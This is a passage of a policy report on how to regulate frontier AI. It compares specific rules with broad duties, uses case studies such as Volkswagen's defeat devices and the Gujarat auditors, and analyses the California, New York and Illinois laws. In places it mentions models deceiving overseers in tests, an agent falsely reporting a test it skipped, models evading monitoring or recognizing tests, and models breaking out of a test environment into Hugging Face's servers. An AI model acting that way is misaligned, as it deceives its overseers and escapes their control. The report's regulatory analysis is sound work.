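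- **B: Many safety practices are new.** This is less true than it was. Many developers now have safety frameworks, so a legislature has examples to draw on when it decides what a framework must contain. It is harder to be specific about tests. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that measurements get less reliable as people optimize for them, and that regulators need ways to notice when this happens.

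- **C: Developers are best placed to improve safety practices.** They still have the money, many of the best researchers and full access to their own models. But a law could give outside researchers more access, which would reduce the developers' advantage.

- **D: Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.** The competitive clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks support this, although OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the two can coincide. Schuett and colleagues admit that the assumption doesn't clearly favor either approach. A company that would interpret a broad duty selfishly might also look for loopholes in a specific rule.

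- **E: Regulators lack expertise and information.** Laws such as California's SB 53 now give regulators some information. Expertise is harder to obtain by passing a law. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, expect governments to need years to build the capacity to govern the most powerful AI, and argue that they should therefore start before it exists.

- **F: Regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules.** The approach depends heavily on this, and US regulators have had little chance to show it. ARI says that no law on the books requires a developer's practices to be adequate for the risks. Finding a hole in a safety case is often easier than writing a test protocol that works for every model. But a regulator that rejects a model for deceiving its overseers in 4 percent of tests must have some idea of what rate is acceptable, and by then it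 could write at least part of a rule.

- **G: Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.** This is true of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which can afford lawyers and delays. It may not be true of smaller companies, so it depends on whom the law covers.

Assumptions A and E still support starting with broad duties, at least for evaluations and safeguards. Assumption F is the weakest point, because a government that cannot yet judge a safety case gains little by asking for one.

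### Arguments for more specific rules

ARI thinks developers have already had their chance to set the standards. It says they retreated from their own commitments because there was no outside standard, and argues that principles are a useful starting point but seldom make good legislative text. Its evidence is stronger against voluntary promises than against legal duties, since a regulator enforcing a duty could have objected when developers retreated. Still, if ARI is right that no law requires adequate safeguards, US states have let developers write their own policies without the close supervision that Schuett and colleagues wanted.

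Wide discretion can also make government unpredictable. ARI reports that federal officials in effect limited Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme and wants a clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model. However, its own proposal would penalize developers that fail to "adequately evaluate and address" risks, and someone would still have to decide what is adequate. A law can specify who decides, by what deadline and on what evidence, even if it can't yet define "adequate" precisely.

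Companies want to know what they will have to do to release a frontier system before they spend the money to build it. These systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Schuett and colleagues agree that certainty encourages long-term investment, but point out that a long list of technical requirements can also be expensive to interpret. A lenient rule provides as much certainty as a strict one, so companies' wish for certainty does little to settle how strict a rule should be.

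EU regulators presume that a company has complied with the law if it follows a technical standard from an officially appointed body. The standard is voluntary, so companies get some certainty without all having to use one method. This approach would work for AI security sooner than for tests of deception, because a standards body has to know what good practice is before it can write a standard.

The economist James Broughel wants governments to show evidence of a problem, and to weigh costs against benefits, before they regulate AI. The costs are easier to estimate for a specific rule. Suppose a testing rule costs each of six developers $20 million a year. If the only benefit is a lower chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage, the rule is worth its $120 million annual cost if it reduces that chance by more than 0.012 percentage points a year. Nobody can measure so small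 a change, so the answer depends on judgment about how likely a catastrophe is and how much the tests help. A duty to keep risk "acceptable" is even harder to assess, because nobody knows in advance what companies would do to comply.

Broughel's demand is reasonable for expensive rules, but it can become circular if companies hold most of the evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that, at least for now, one of the main tasks of frontier regulation is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. Reporting requirements are a good place to start because they are relatively cheap and produce the evidence that a later cost-benefit analysis would need.

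### When a rule measures the wrong thing

A specific rule often relies on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what lawmakers care about. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where the proxy fails to serve its purpose. The idea comes from AI research. OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to circle endlessly collecting them instead of finishing the race. Similarly, a law can be overinclusive, covering things lawmakers had no reason to regulate, or underinclusive, missing things they wanted to cover.

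US export controls on supercomputers show how a specific limit can become outdated and also stop serving its purpose. In 1991, the controls applied to computers capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the government raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, to 85 billion, about 436 times the original figure. By the late 1990s, buyers could also link many ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so even an up-to-date limit no longer prevented anyone from getting that much computing power. The government kept using theoretical operations per second as its measure until 2006.

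Laws on frontier AI use a similar proxy, the number of operations used in training. As Schuett and colleagues note, training compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are a proxy for its risk. As computing gets cheaper, more models cross any fixed threshold. Better algorithms also let developers achieve the same capability with less computing, so models below the threshold become more capable. From 2017 to 2021, the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5.

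*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were about to pass the threshold, which dates from 2023. Experts and EU governments had called for an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one.

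The threshold can also miss capable models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a counterpart also trained to reason at length before answering. The additional training took little computing but raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 48 to 77 percent. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it use more computing after training, which the EU threshold doesn't count. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that normally takes 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24, a tenth of the EU threshold, if the model compensates by using more computing when it answers.

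Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computing used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a run that crashed. If a model keeps learning after release, the total could grow for as long as people use it. A regulator can answer these questions, but different states may answer them differently, and developers may try to stay just below the threshold.

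Researchers disagree about whether to keep these thresholds, as *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) documents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sara Hooker's view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends them as a first filter, because training compute correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls them one of the best options currently available.

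Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes using training compute to determine which models developers must evaluate, then using the evaluation results to determine what happens next. This greatly reduces the harm from an overinclusive threshold, since the developer of a harmless model only has to test it. But it doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, which may never be tested.

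### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this problem by regulating large developers instead of individual models. The law might cover companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development. US law often takes this approach in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US firms produce frontier systems.

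This approach would cover a small but capable model if its developer is large. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release, but probably used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. The law could also address risks that aren't specific to one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or the theft of an important algorithm. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still allow some requirements for individual models, as part of the company's broader duties.

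Spending is also a proxy. A small company might build a dangerous model cheaply by adapting someone else's, while a large one might spend billions on harmless products. A company could also stay under a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries, unless the law adds their spending together. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. A law that applied to developers exceeding either one would miss fewer dangerous models but would cover more companies that pose little risk.

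Legislatures can also make it easier to repair a proxy that fails. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, so that courts can interpret it accordingly, and regularly reviewing whether the rule still works, though it notes that US agencies often treat such reviews as a formality. An agency can update a rule quickly when it wants to. After the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to comply and kept selling them there. In October 2023, the Commerce Department announced a rule that covered the modified chips and put it into effect in less than a week by waiving the usual 30-day wait. But this came a year after the original restrictions, and several generations of AI models can appear in that time.

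## What happened when other industries used these kinds of rules?

Regulators of buildings, cars, factories and oil platforms have used performance standards, planning duties and outside audits for decades. New Zealand's leaky homes, Volkswagen's diesel cars and the Piper Alpha oil platform are famous failures. They show how a type of rule can fail, or what happened afterward, but not how often such rules fail. Studies of pollution planning in US states and of auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat give better evidence of what a rule achieved, because they compare plants under different rules.

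### Leaky homes in New Zealand

New Zealand's government wanted more innovation and efficiency in building, so it replaced its prescriptive rules with a performance-based code that took effect on January 1, 1993. Under the new code, roofs and outside walls had to keep out water that could cause damage, but builders could choose how. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, they could propose an "alternative solution" to the official designs, and the authorities would judge it using tests, expert advice and comparisons with approved documents. The same law let private certifiers compete with local councils to inspect buildings.

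From the mid-1990s, Mediterranean-style houses became popular in New Zealand. They had no eaves to keep rain off the walls, and often no gap behind the cladding for water to drain away. After 1995, many also had frames of untreated timber. Much of the country's heavy rain comes with strong wind, which drove water through cracks and joints into the walls, and the frames rotted. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) points out that the industry adopted these features at different times and for different reasons. Each one removed a defense that had kept traditional houses dry, and nobody foresaw the effect of removing them all.

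In 2009, the consultancy PwC estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes built between 1992 and 2008 had the problem, with a range of 22,000 to 89,000, and that dealing with them would cost NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 per home. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* (Easton, 2010) reports higher estimates, of up to NZ$33 billion for 110,000 homes. Some defects took decades to appear. *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies* (Mosley, 2025) describes a complex of 61 townhouses in Auckland, built around 2000, whose defects emerged in 2024. The price of a unit fell from NZ$850,000 to about NZ$420,000, and the owners could not sue because the law bars claims made ten years or more after the faulty work.

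None of these figures measures the harm the rule change caused. PwC counted the cost of fixing the homes, but a fair comparison would also count the benefits of more efficient building and leave out homes that would have leaked anyway. Some probably would have, since the trade magazine Build (2021) dates the riskiest buildings from the late 1980s, before the code existed. Layton estimated the net cost at about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 values. According to Zuccollo and Hensen, a productivity gain of 1.8 percent a year would have been enough to offset it. They call the evidence of a net loss inconclusive because it is unclear whether the industry gained that much.

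People also disagree about what failed. An article in the trade magazine Building Today argues that the standard itself was sound because no leaky building complied with the code. Leaky buildings breached the code almost by definition, since it prohibited walls from letting in damaging water. But the standard gave buyers little protection if inspectors couldn't tell whether a new type of wall met it until the frame had rotted. The political scientist Peter May argued in a 2003 study of the crisis that the new system had given builders more flexibility without making them accountable enough for the results. An official inquiry, the Hunn report, also identified a lack of accountability as the common factor. Councils paid most of the compensation because many of the companies that had designed and built the homes no longer existed.

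Mumford (2010), in *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, concludes that the system "demonstrably failed". Its 2004 replacement was more conservative but still performance-based, so the case is weak evidence against performance standards in general. It is stronger evidence against relying on one when the results take years to appear and the companies responsible may not survive to pay for the damage.

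### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The US limit on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, was far more exact than New Zealand's rule on damp. The Volkswagen cars in the emissions scandal were allowed to emit no more than 0.07 grams per mile, measured in a laboratory while the car followed a set pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that recognized the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road.

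Volkswagen had a commercial reason to cheat on emissions tests. AEI's *The Volkswagen emissions scandal and the urge for collective punishment* describes one type of emission control, a trap that collects nitrogen oxides and has to burn extra fuel to clean itself. This lowers the car's fuel economy and performance. Buyers notice both effects, but they can't see nitrogen oxides and bear only a tiny part of the harm from them.

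Researchers found the problem by testing cars outside the laboratory. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, made by BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the standard was achievable. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its models for the next year. By then, according to The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, it had evaded the limit for seven years. About 11 million cars worldwide had the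 cheating software.

US law already banned these "defeat devices", as The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* notes. Regulators had also seen similar cheating before. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* compares the case with a 1998 lawsuit against the leading makers of heavy-duty diesel engines, which had programmed their engines to save fuel and pollute more during highway driving. Those companies paid $83 million in penalties, or about $64 for each of the 1.3 million engines involved, although they also agreed to spend much more on cleaner engines. Volkswagen's US settlement later cost $14.7 billion, but a company deciding in 2008 whether to cheat would have known only about the earlier, smaller penalties.

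In Europe, a car could pass the laboratory test and pollute heavily on the road even without such blatant cheating. For example, some manufacturers reduced emission controls in cold weather and argued that the law allowed this to protect the engine. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation reported that newer European diesel cars emitted on average about seven times the legal limit on the road. The EU responded by adding a road test in 2017, and roadside measurements later showed much lower emissions from cars approved under it.

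The EU kept the performance standard and improved how it measured emissions. Emission limits had already greatly reduced pollution from new cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that new cars are about 99 percent cleaner for common pollutants than 1970 models. The Volkswagen case shows that an exact limit and a ban on cheating aren't enough if a company can predict the test, gains from violating the standard outside the test, and expects nobody to check.

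### Pollution plans in US states

In the 1990s, 14 US states had management-based laws that required manufacturing plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce the risk. In Massachusetts, for example, a plant had to write a plan for using fewer toxic chemicals but did not have to carry it out.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested this using data on just over 31,000 plants across the country. She compared changes in toxic releases at plants that had to plan and plants that did not. This is better than checking whether pollution fell after a law passed, because pollution was also falling in other states. Plants covered by the laws reduced their total releases more, and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. The extra reduction in releases was about 30 percent, but Bennear could detect it for only about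 six years after a state adopted its law.

One explanation is that planning helped managers notice cheap improvements, and that after a few years they had made most of them. Many of these improvements would have saved money, since a plant that wastes less of a chemical also has to buy less of it. If this explanation is right, the result supports planning duties most strongly where companies have overlooked changes that are in their own interest. It is weaker evidence for planning duties in alignment, where a good plan may identify a problem that takes two months to fix while rivals go ahead with their releases.

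The data have weaknesses too. Plants reported their own releases to the government, and Bennear measured total pounds, even though some chemicals are much more dangerous per pound than others. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on the same kind of law, warns that closer monitoring can raise or lower the releases that plants report, depending on how well regulators can verify them. A law could therefore appear to work because plants underreported more, or appear to fail because they reported more honestly. But the same project found strong evidence that pollution prevention programs can affect toxic releases, so Bennear's finding is less likely to be a fluke.

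### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat had exact limits on pollution and required its dirtier plants to hire an outside auditor every year. Audit teams needed technical qualifications, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants in the study paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably skipped some measurements.

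Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have audits, and randomly assigned about half to the new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
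- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

To learn how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants still using it. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported 7 percent of those plants as over the limit, but the engineers found that 59 percent were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

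The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. This suggests the improvement came from the incentives, not from finding more honest auditors.

The plants then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). For one common measure of water pollution, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter, and the legal limit is 30. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the overall reduction at 28 percent. The 0.21 figure depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1 percent of readings are capped. Air pollution did not clearly fall.

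The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for exceeding a limit by less than half, but did so in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore cleaned up, while plants slightly over the limit had little reason to change. Honest audits gave the regulator better information, but plants responded to the punishment they expected.

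The experiment could not show how much each of the four changes contributed, but auditors' readings rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Two years was also too short to see whether auditors would eventually collude with the engineers who checked them. The results were still convincing enough to change policy. According to 3ie (2019), which funded the study, Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and put them into effect in 2015. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) reports that India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random.

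This is the strongest evidence of the five cases, and it bears directly on laws that require AI developers to have compliance audits, especially if developers can choose their own auditors. The main difference is that a pollution reading is much easier to check than an auditor's opinion that a developer's safeguards are adequate. A second engineer can repeat the reading ten days later and expect a similar number. A bonus for accuracy would therefore be harder to calculate for AI audits.

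### Safety cases in the North Sea

On July 6, 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform off Scotland, and 167 people died. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing the valve was missing. The government had inspected the platform weeks earlier. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, called the inspections superficial and thought that detailed rules had encouraged companies to aim for compliance instead of thinking about their own hazards. He also recommended moving offshore safety regulation out of the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production.

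The government accepted his recommendations, and in 1992 it required a safety case for every platform. The operator had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show that it had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable. By November 1995, no platform could operate unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the new offshore regulator, had accepted its safety case. This requirement is a management-based rule with an adequacy assessment. Britain also kept some prescriptive rules. In 1989 it had ordered operators to fit emergency valves on pipelines, because gas from pipelines had fed the fire on Piper Alpha.

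No British platform had a disaster on this scale in the next 30 years, which is encouraging but weak evidence that safety cases work. Suppose such disasters had previously happened about once every 25 years, which roughly fits British experience up to 1988. There would then be a 30 percent chance of seeing none in 30 years even if safety had not improved.

Gas and oil leaks are more common than disasters, so they give a better idea of the trend. HSE recorded 61 major or significant leaks in 2008–09, the fewest since it took over, but 85 the following year. The long-term decline suggests platforms became safer. However, the new regulator, the emergency valves and the shock of the disaster could all have contributed, and there was no comparison group of platforms without safety cases.

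There is also evidence that accepted safety cases did not always describe what happened on the platform. HSE inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007 and found widespread weaknesses in the maintenance of safety-critical equipment. A more serious failure occurred outside the oil industry in 2006, when a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

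The North Sea experience therefore offers some support for requiring companies to argue that their operations are safe, provided that a capable regulator can reject the argument and later carry out inspections to check whether it is true. The experience cannot show how much of the improvement came from the safety cases themselves.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Regulators learn fastest when harm is common. Some failures of AI models are common enough to count, such as an agent reporting that it ran a test it skipped. A government could find out within months whether a rule had reduced them. It could not do this for catastrophes, but it could follow the North Sea's example and count warning signs, such as models evading monitoring or getting into systems without permission. A fall in these counts would be less reassuring than a fall in gas leaks, because engineers understand how a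 leak becomes an explosion, but nobody knows how closely a model's small deceptions predict a disaster.

Measurement is harder for AI too. The same gases can be measured in a laboratory and on a highway, so researchers could expose Volkswagen with portable instruments and a few cars. There is no similar unit for measuring a model's honesty. Volkswagen's engineers had to write special software to detect the test, but AI models can sometimes recognize a test without anyone designing them to. Outsiders can buy access to a released model and see how it behaves, but they cannot do this for a model that a company uses only internally, so regulators would need legal access to records of that use.

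Expertise could be easier to concentrate in AI regulation than it was in building regulation. New Zealand relied on dozens of local councils and many private certifiers to judge unfamiliar building methods. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* describes weak feedback in this decentralized system. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so one agency with a small expert staff could follow all of them closely. However, experts on AI still disagree about what would count as good evidence that a model is safe, whereas offshore engineers had studied fires and explosions for decades before HSE began judging safety cases.

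The greatest difference is how much failure society can tolerate. New Zealand took 11 years to replace its building law, which was tolerable because most of the damage could be repaired. Volkswagen bought back or modified its cars. Fixing the rules after a failure might also be acceptable for an AI model that makes mistakes in office work, although the model would probably be obsolete before a new law took effect. It would not be acceptable for a model that could help cause mass deaths. Britain introduced safety cases after 167 people had died and a detailed inquiry had examined what went wrong. For the worst risks from AI, legislators have to decide what to require without such evidence.

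## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws require?

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York enacted the RAISE Act that December and amended it in 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template. The template is mainly a management-based rule, which requires a large developer to write a plan for controlling catastrophic risk, publish it and follow it. None of the laws sets a level of safety that a model has to reach, although legislators in California and New York proposed one in earlier bills.

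### SB 53 step by step

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but most of it applies only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers have a few duties, but in AGORA's copy of the statute, the penalty clause covers only large ones. A start-up with revenue below the threshold that trained such a model and published nothing about it would break the law but owe no fine under that clause.

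A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters. It must explain how the company sets the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover outside assessors, recognized standards, security for unreleased model weights, responses to incidents, internal governance, updates to the framework, and the risk from models the company uses internally.

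The company must then comply with its own safety framework. This is the law's most important change, because frameworks were voluntary before and a developer that ignored its own mainly risked bad publicity. The company must review its framework every year and can change it at any time, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when or before it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements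 about these risks or its compliance, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and covers four kinds of incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only above 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model counts only if it subverts the developer's controls and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

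It is doubtful that the 2026 attack on Hugging Face met this definition. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and got into Hugging Face's servers, but no injuries were reported and the damage was far less than $1 billion. Only the deception category could apply, and lawyers could argue whether breaking out of a test environment is a "deceptive technique" and whether the incident showed a large enough increase in risk. SB 53 may therefore not have required a report on one of the best-known safety failures of the year. If OpenAI did file one, the public can't request it, because the law exempts incident reports from California's public records act.

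The law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A product engineer who doesn't have those responsibilities but notices that a required test never ran would have to rely on California's general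 whistleblower law.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each.

### What the developer decides for itself

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe thresholds and safeguards, but lets the developer choose them. One company could decide that a model needs extra protection once it can help a biology student culture a dangerous virus. Another could wait until its model can guide a complete novice through making a weapon. Both would comply if they described their thresholds, tested for them and did what they had promised. The minimum for all large developers is therefore to plan, disclose and keep their commitments.

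The legislature seems to have known this. It wrote in the law's findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the law imposes no general duty to take that care. A California Assembly analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

A law that punishes broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose Developer A commits in its framework to four weeks of testing by two outside firms before every release, and does this for nine of its ten models. Developer B commits to outside testing "where appropriate" and arranges it for five of its ten models. Developer A has broken the law once, while Developer B was less careful but has probably not broken it at all.

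A framework can be somewhat vague, but one that left out thresholds entirely would not comply, and the developer could be fined. But the fine is too small to influence the drafting much. Other lawsuits are a bigger worry, because anyone suing a company for misleading the public can quote its published commitments. A company preparing to sell shares has particular reason to be careful about what it puts in writing.

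Supporters of transparency can reply that publication also pushes developers to make stronger commitments. Journalists, researchers and rival companies can compare the frameworks and embarrass a developer whose commitments are weak. Employees can ask why their company promises less than its competitor. Transparency reports must also summarize test results, so outsiders learn something about the model even if the framework is vague.

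This pressure is real but uneven. The law requires every framework to cover the same ten topics but sets no common tests or units, so a reader may not be able to tell which of two companies has the stricter threshold. Companies can also redact information to protect trade secrets or security. Shame works best on a company with something to lose, such as customers who care about the risk or researchers who might leave, and the developer most likely to cut corners on catastrophic risk may have neither.

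The fines add little deterrence. In the two-developer game described earlier, a fine had to exceed $4 billion to deter haste if inspectors caught half of all violations. At the same detection rate, a $1 million fine deters only shortcuts worth less than $500,000. Even the smallest company in the law's upper tier takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. The Attorney General could allege several violations over one release, but would need thousands to reach the fine required in the game. The penalty clause also does not let the state hold back a model until the developer completes the missing work.

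### What legislators took out

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much stricter. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk, and required them to undergo an annual outside audit and be able to shut a model down completely. According to LegiPlex, it would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models. The Attorney General could have sued over a violation of any provision, according to Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers*.

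Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. Yet SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it has the weakness that Newsom identified. The main difference is that it requires little of the developers it covers. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

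New York's law went through a similar change. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, and the amended version does not include the ban.

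The fines shrank along with the duties. In the table below, the second figure in each pair is the maximum for repeat violations. SB 1047's percentages applied to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

| | Required level of safety | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Reasonable care, and no release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of the computing used to train the model |
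| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53 (2025) | None | $1 million |
| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (2026) | None | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million. That is far below the $4 billion needed in the game, so losing the duty of care mattered more than losing the fines.

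There is a reasonable case for removing the duty, because a developer might have learned what "unreasonable" meant only by losing in court. A law with few requirements was also easier to pass. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says Newsom promoted the law as a blueprint for other states. Two other states then adopted similar laws.

But the duty would have covered a case that SB 53 does not. Suppose a developer's published framework allows it to release a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, as long as the terms of use forbid that use. Under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, the Attorney General could have argued that the release was unreasonable, and rivals' stricter safeguards would have been good evidence. Under SB 53, the state would have to find a broken commitment, a missing document or a false statement, and there might not be one. Ordinary negligence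 law still applies, but people usually can't use it until they have been harmed.

### New York's final law

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same thresholds as SB 53 and requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report on them each year.

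That office may matter more than the shorter deadline. California sends its reports to an emergency agency and leaves enforcement to the Attorney General, whose staff also handle many other matters, from consumer fraud to environmental law. A small office that deals only with frontier developers could build the expertise that regulators lack, but it would still have no legal standard for telling a developer that its safeguards are too weak.

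### What an Illinois auditor certifies

SB 315 repeats most of SB 53, often word for word. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, but the framework and audit requirements start a year later. From 2027, a large developer must file a statement identifying its owners and contacts, and must pay a share of the cost of administering the law. It must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred.

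The audit is the main addition, and neither California nor New York requires one. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, the company must hire an independent third party every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the lead auditor signs a report "certifying the results of the audit". The report has to include:

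- whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff responsibility for compliance and the power to ensure it
- the auditor's methods, staff and conflicts of interest

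The auditor checks whether a developer complied with its own framework, and does not certify that the framework is adequate or that a model is safe. Suppose the framework allows release only if a model deceives its overseers in fewer than 5 percent of test scenarios. The auditor checks that the developer ran the test, got a result below 5 percent and summarized it accurately. Releasing a model that deceived its overseers in 6 percent of scenarios would be a material deviation, but the same model would pass if the framework had set the limit at 50 percent.

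The review of internal controls goes somewhat further. For example, an auditor could report that the person responsible for the framework had no power to delay a launch. That would be useful because hidden shortcuts often depend on who can overrule whom.

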